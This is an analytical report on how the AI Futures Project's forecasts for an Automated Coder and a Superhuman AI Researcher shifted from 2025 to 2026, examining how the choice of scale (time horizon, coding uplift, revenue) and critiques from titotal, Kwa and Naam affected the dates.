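A computational physicist who writes as titotal objected to the structure of this model. With the 10% rule, the doubling times never add up to more than 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, however many doublings there are. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at 45 months, and the formula gives meaningless values after that. If AI had started with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would still reach ten years in just under 45 months, only eight months later than in the table.

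The forecast was therefore insensitive to inputs that should matter, such as the current horizon and the threshold, and very sensitive to the 10%, which the first version treated as exactly known. An update that Lifland dated May 2025 added uncertainty about the 10% and made superexponential growth more likely to begin at longer horizons. It also moved the horizon-based model's median from August 2027 to February 2029, mostly because it better modeled diminishing returns to research. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges that some of the criticisms helped in developing the next model.

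The 10% rule is also a choice of scale. After n doublings, the time used is proportional to 1 − 0.9^n. Since n is the base-2 logarithm of h/h₀, where h is the horizon and h₀ is its starting value, this equals

1 − (h/h₀)^λ, with λ = log₂ 0.9 ≈ −0.15

Progress is therefore steady on one of Box and Cox's scales, slightly to the tasks-per-hour side of the logarithm, where λ is 0. In the example of the company and its programmers, spreading belief evenly over this scale gives a 59% chance that the threshold is at most 1,000 hours, compared with 50% for the logarithm. The difference is small because the range in that example ends at 10,000 hours. Over a range that extends to 1,200 years, the same change in λ removes four years from the interval.

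### Do longer tasks get easier?

One argument for superexponential growth is that AI will eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length. If this means an infinite horizon, steady doubling can never reach it. But METR measures a model's success rate, not whether the model does better than a person. As long as success becomes less likely on longer tasks, even a vastly superhuman AI has a finite horizon. The argument also assumes that the current path will produce such an AI. Someone who doubts this could use the same reasoning to conclude that it won't.

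The other argument is that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs to learn little to manage a two-month one, while going from one hour to two may require learning to plan. This seems plausible for people, and employers rely on it when they use a week's trial to choose someone for a job lasting years. It is a weaker guide to AI, which can already pass many work trials for jobs it cannot do. Long tasks may also be harder for AI to learn because there are fewer worked examples of them.

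Faster growth since 2024 does not settle whether the trend is superexponential. Kokotajlo preferred a superexponential curve on theoretical grounds, but he noted that progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, including ones where nobody expects superexponential growth. He thought a better explanation was that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing at the same pace.

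### December 2025: from horizon to effective compute

The December model used the required horizon to find a required level of effective compute:

1. It matches METR's measured horizons to estimates of the effective compute behind each model.
2. It extends that relationship until the horizon reaches the forecaster's requirement for an Automated Coder.
3. It takes the effective compute at that point as the threshold, and simulates when a leading company will reach it.

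A parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor determines whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less effective compute than the one before. A value of 1 means every doubling takes the same amount, and a lower value means each takes less than the one before.

The forecasters still had to choose a horizon, and Kokotajlo was openly unsure whether the right one was one month or 100 years. His median was three years. Lifland's was about 125 years, more than twelve times the figure he gave in April for the harder milestone. In the earlier table, raising the requirement from ten years to 125 delays the forecast by 16 months if the doubling time is constant, but by less than three months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. A forecaster who expects superexponential growth can therefore choose a very long horizon without pushing the forecast date back much.

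Kokotajlo also made growth exponential while keeping his other parameters fixed, which delayed his forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, the forecast was 2030. But he doubted that the other parameters should stay fixed, because someone who believes in steady doublings interprets horizons differently and might choose a different threshold. The growth factor and the threshold are linked, so varying one alone can exaggerate its effect.

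METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, reports that the growth factor alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizon was too poorly defined to determine that factor and built a model that does not use time horizon. His model has eight parameters instead of 33, and its main quantity is f, the share of AI research and development that AI can do. The log-odds of f rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute.

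This moves the prior to another quantity, the increase in effective compute needed to raise f from 50% to 73%, or one unit of log-odds. Kwa's educated guess for this increase was a range of roughly 4.5-fold to 67-fold. The model never reaches full automation, so he forecast the date of 99% automation instead, with a median in 2032.

The AI Futures Project's model avoids that problem by using an automation curve that levels off at 105%, so the curve passes 100% at a finite level of effective compute. Kwa calls the 105% ceiling somewhat arbitrary, and the choice of ceiling has a large effect. On the underlying S-shaped curve, full automation comes at log-odds of 3.0 with a ceiling of 105% and at 4.6 with a ceiling of 101%.

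### April 2026: a new model lowers the threshold

In April, Kokotajlo cut his threshold from three years to one in response to Claude Opus 4.6. His reasoning could be sound. If an AI with a horizon of several hours is more useful than he expected, a given horizon represents more real ability than he thought, so the threshold on METR's scale should be lower.

But AI Futures Project also added Opus 4.6's measured horizon to the trend that month, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The same model therefore moved the forecast earlier in two ways. This is legitimate if Kokotajlo's impression came from using the model on real work, but if it came partly from the model's test results, he counted some of the evidence twice. To write down a likelihood, he would have had to separate what he learned from using the model from what he learned from its test results.

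The lower threshold had a modest effect. Lowering it by a factor of three removes 1.6 doublings, which take about six months at his new doubling time, or less if doublings get easier. His median for the Automated Coder moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved at least as far, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the group reports no change to his required horizon.

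### August 2026: coding uplift

Kokotajlo wrote in December that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extend if the data existed. By August the group thought it had enough data to try. Lifland and colleagues said they made the change because nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder and because people disagreed strongly about superexponential growth.

Their simplest version needs only three numbers. Let u be the current uplift, U the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and d the time in which uplift minus one doubles. The wait is then

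d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d. The wait is 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of 1 means that AI does not help at all. Kwa's model gives a further reason. Suppose AI does a share f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The uplift is then 1/(1 − f), and

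u − 1 = f/(1 − f)

Uplift minus one therefore equals the odds of f, the automated share, so if uplift minus one grows exponentially, the log-odds of f grow at a constant rate. On this simple view, Kokotajlo's forecast runs from 50% automation to 95%.

The next table changes one of his three numbers at a time. The calculation is original to this report, and most of the alternative values come from the group's discussion.

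| Change | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 10 | December 2027 |
| Threshold of 32, the median in the group's full model | September 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The main advantage of this scale over time horizon is that moving the threshold from 10 to 32 changes the date by only nine months. A tenfold change in the threshold shifts the date by about as much on either scale, but Lifland's prior on the time horizon spanned more than four orders of magnitude.

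Much of the uncertainty has moved to the present level of uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. It came from a METR study whose range of 1.04 to 1.2 is probably too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. At the other extreme, an Anthropic staff survey from April gave an average of 4. Small differences near 1 matter a great deal on this scale, since going from 1.04 to 2 takes more than four and a half doublings of uplift minus one. However, forecasters can in principle measure current uplift, unlike the threshold.

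### Where the scale starts

The raw survey figures show the effect of subtracting one most clearly. Anthropic's surveys put coding uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and, seven months later, at 4. The following illustration, which is original to this report, extrapolates from these two figures to an uplift of 20 in two ways.

| Quantity that grows exponentially | Growth over seven months | Doubling time | Further time to reach 20 |
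|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift minus one | 0.25 to 3, or 12-fold | 2.0 months | 5 months |
| Uplift | 1.25 to 4, or 3.2-fold | 4.2 months | 10 months |

The wait doubles even though the data and the threshold are the same. Both quantities are on logarithmic scales, so a forecaster who has chosen "the logarithm of uplift" must still decide where to put zero.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR later found that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. Six months after the April survey, the first method predicts an uplift of about 26 and the second about 11. The reported figure is closer to the second prediction, but this is weak evidence because METR used informal polls and asked about all of the employees' work, not just coding. Growth in uplift minus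 one could also have slowed.

The two survey figures are not fully comparable either. AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that the 1.25 was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey. The later survey was about an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Correcting for this raised the doubling time from two months to about 3.5, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. His forecast therefore relied much more on judgement than on the raw surveys.

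The same choice of zero had already caused an error. The 2025 model estimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to interpolate exponentially in the speed-up minus one, but their code left out the subtraction. Halfway between speed-ups of 1.1 and 8.5, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06 instead of 1.87. They later estimated that this mistake shifted the model's median by about nine months.

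### Revenue and the agreement between methods

The third method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the group extended this relationship and guessed how much the company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power the company reserves for customers. The group expected revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. At sixfold growth, a tenfold error in the required revenue would shift the date by about 15 months.

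The group combined the three methods in a weighted mixture, giving uplift the most weight. All three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so independently and took this as a reason for slightly more confidence.

The methods are not fully independent. Each sets the effective compute required for an Automated Coder within the same larger model, so they share its projections of computing power, staff and research progress. An error in those projections would move all three dates in the same direction. The same people also chose the parameters for every method. The group acknowledges that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views, although it tried to choose the parameters before looking at the results. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift parameters.

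Averaging three estimates with errors of equal size reduces the typical error by 42% if the errors are independent, but by only 11% if they have a correlation of 0.7. Nobody knows the real correlation here, but the estimates share projections and authors, which suggests it is high. Highly correlated estimates would also tend to agree even if they were all wrong.

The forecasts varied much more between forecasters than between methods. The table shows each forecaster's overall August forecast for the Automated Coder, taken from a chart by Lifland and colleagues. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

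| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their early dates are within five months of each other, but their late dates are 40 years apart. Part of that gap comes from adjustments outside the model. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%. Lifland allowed more time for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data.

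### November 2026: evidence the model did not expect

In November METR published its investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive model had given that outcome a probability of less than 4%.

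The group switched to a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can replace a company's human researchers as well as its coders. The group tried several ways of forecasting this milestone, each with its own scale.

| What the method extends | Forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them | July or September 2027 |
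| Speed-ups that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now thought this AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

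The earliest date needs the most caution. The evidence was so unexpected that only a small set of extreme runs matched it. Those runs' parameters come from the tails of the priors, which forecasters usually consider least carefully. The forecast became later when the group also required the runs to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

The estimate of 1.7 was also imprecise. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its contribution is between 1.24-fold and 2.6-fold. Averaging over that range would give some weight to runs that were much more likely under the model. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but outsiders could not check most of their evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic as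 saying that the report "is missing too much". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

People also disagree about the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. Both could be right, since companies also spend on staff and experiments. If AI caused only 40% of the acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.4-fold, and there would be less to explain with the model.

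Other forecasters were also surprised. The blogger Zvi reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argued that people should have updated months earlier, when the companies described their own progress.

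### Naam's objection: real tasks are much shorter

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that these forecasts rely on measures that greatly overstate what AI can do at work. In internal company data, the real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and the original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

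A gap of this size does not by itself refute Lifland's prior, because he had multiplied his threshold by 20 to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real work, and a factor of 33 falls well within the wide range he put around that number. The objection is stronger against treating a horizon on METR's scale as a description of what AI can do in an office. It also counts against Jurkovic's much lower threshold.

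The required success rate matters too. Lifland and Jurkovic noted in 2025 that horizons on METR's tasks were about five times as long at 50% success as at 80%. The 50% figure may be more relevant to automation if a company can easily check the AI's work and try again, but the 80% figure is more relevant if undetected mistakes would do serious damage.

Naam's stronger point is that the gap between METR's horizons and real ones is growing. Lifland's conversion assumes that they differ by a fixed, if unknown, factor. Suppose METR's horizon doubles every four months and the real one every eight. Going from 16 minutes to Lifland's six months of real work takes about 12 doublings, so AI would need eight years instead of four. The threshold on METR's scale would then rise with every month of progress, so a prior fixed on that scale would give dates that are too early.

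It is too soon to say whether this will continue. Naam's comparison of growth rates covers only June to October, and researchers may give harder tasks to better AI, which would hold down the measured success rate. But companies can collect much more of this data, and Naam rightly criticises Anthropic for publishing less of it than OpenAI. A long record of success on real tasks would help determine the conversion factor, which was the widest part of Lifland's original prior.

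### What moved the dates

The next table tracks the two forecasters who took part longest. The first row is for the superhuman coder and the others are for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast | Scale of the threshold | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Logarithm of time horizon | Not an author | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Logarithm of time horizon, converted to effective compute | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
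| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Mainly uplift minus one, with revenue and time horizon | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Little of this movement came from the prior on the threshold. The group compared its two 2025 models for the superhuman coder using Lifland's parameters, and the newer one gave a date about five years later. About two of those years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone, one from slower growth in computing power and staff, and one from including the computing power that experiments need. Only the remaining year came from updated parameters, mainly those for the growth of time horizons. In August 2026 the group replaced its main scale, but both medians moved by less than eight months.

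This stability is only weak evidence that the scale doesn't matter, because the same people set the parameters on each scale and already had dates in mind. A better test would be to have someone who has not seen the forecasts choose the required horizon, uplift and revenue separately, and then to compare the resulting dates.

The choice of scale had a clearer effect on the range of dates. Changing one growth parameter in the horizon-based model moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder by 21 years, while plausible changes to the threshold in the three-number uplift model moved it by months. This smaller spread is partly a real improvement, because it is easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what horizon it would need. But the uplift model also assumes a constant doubling time, so it leaves out the kind of uncertainty that made the horizon forecasts so wide.

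The group's clearest failure concerned how quickly AI was already accelerating research, where it had given the speed-up a probability of less than 4%. Something was wrong with the model's parameters or structure, but the group could not determine what. The failure does not establish whether the right horizon for an Automated Coder was one month, ten years or 125 years.
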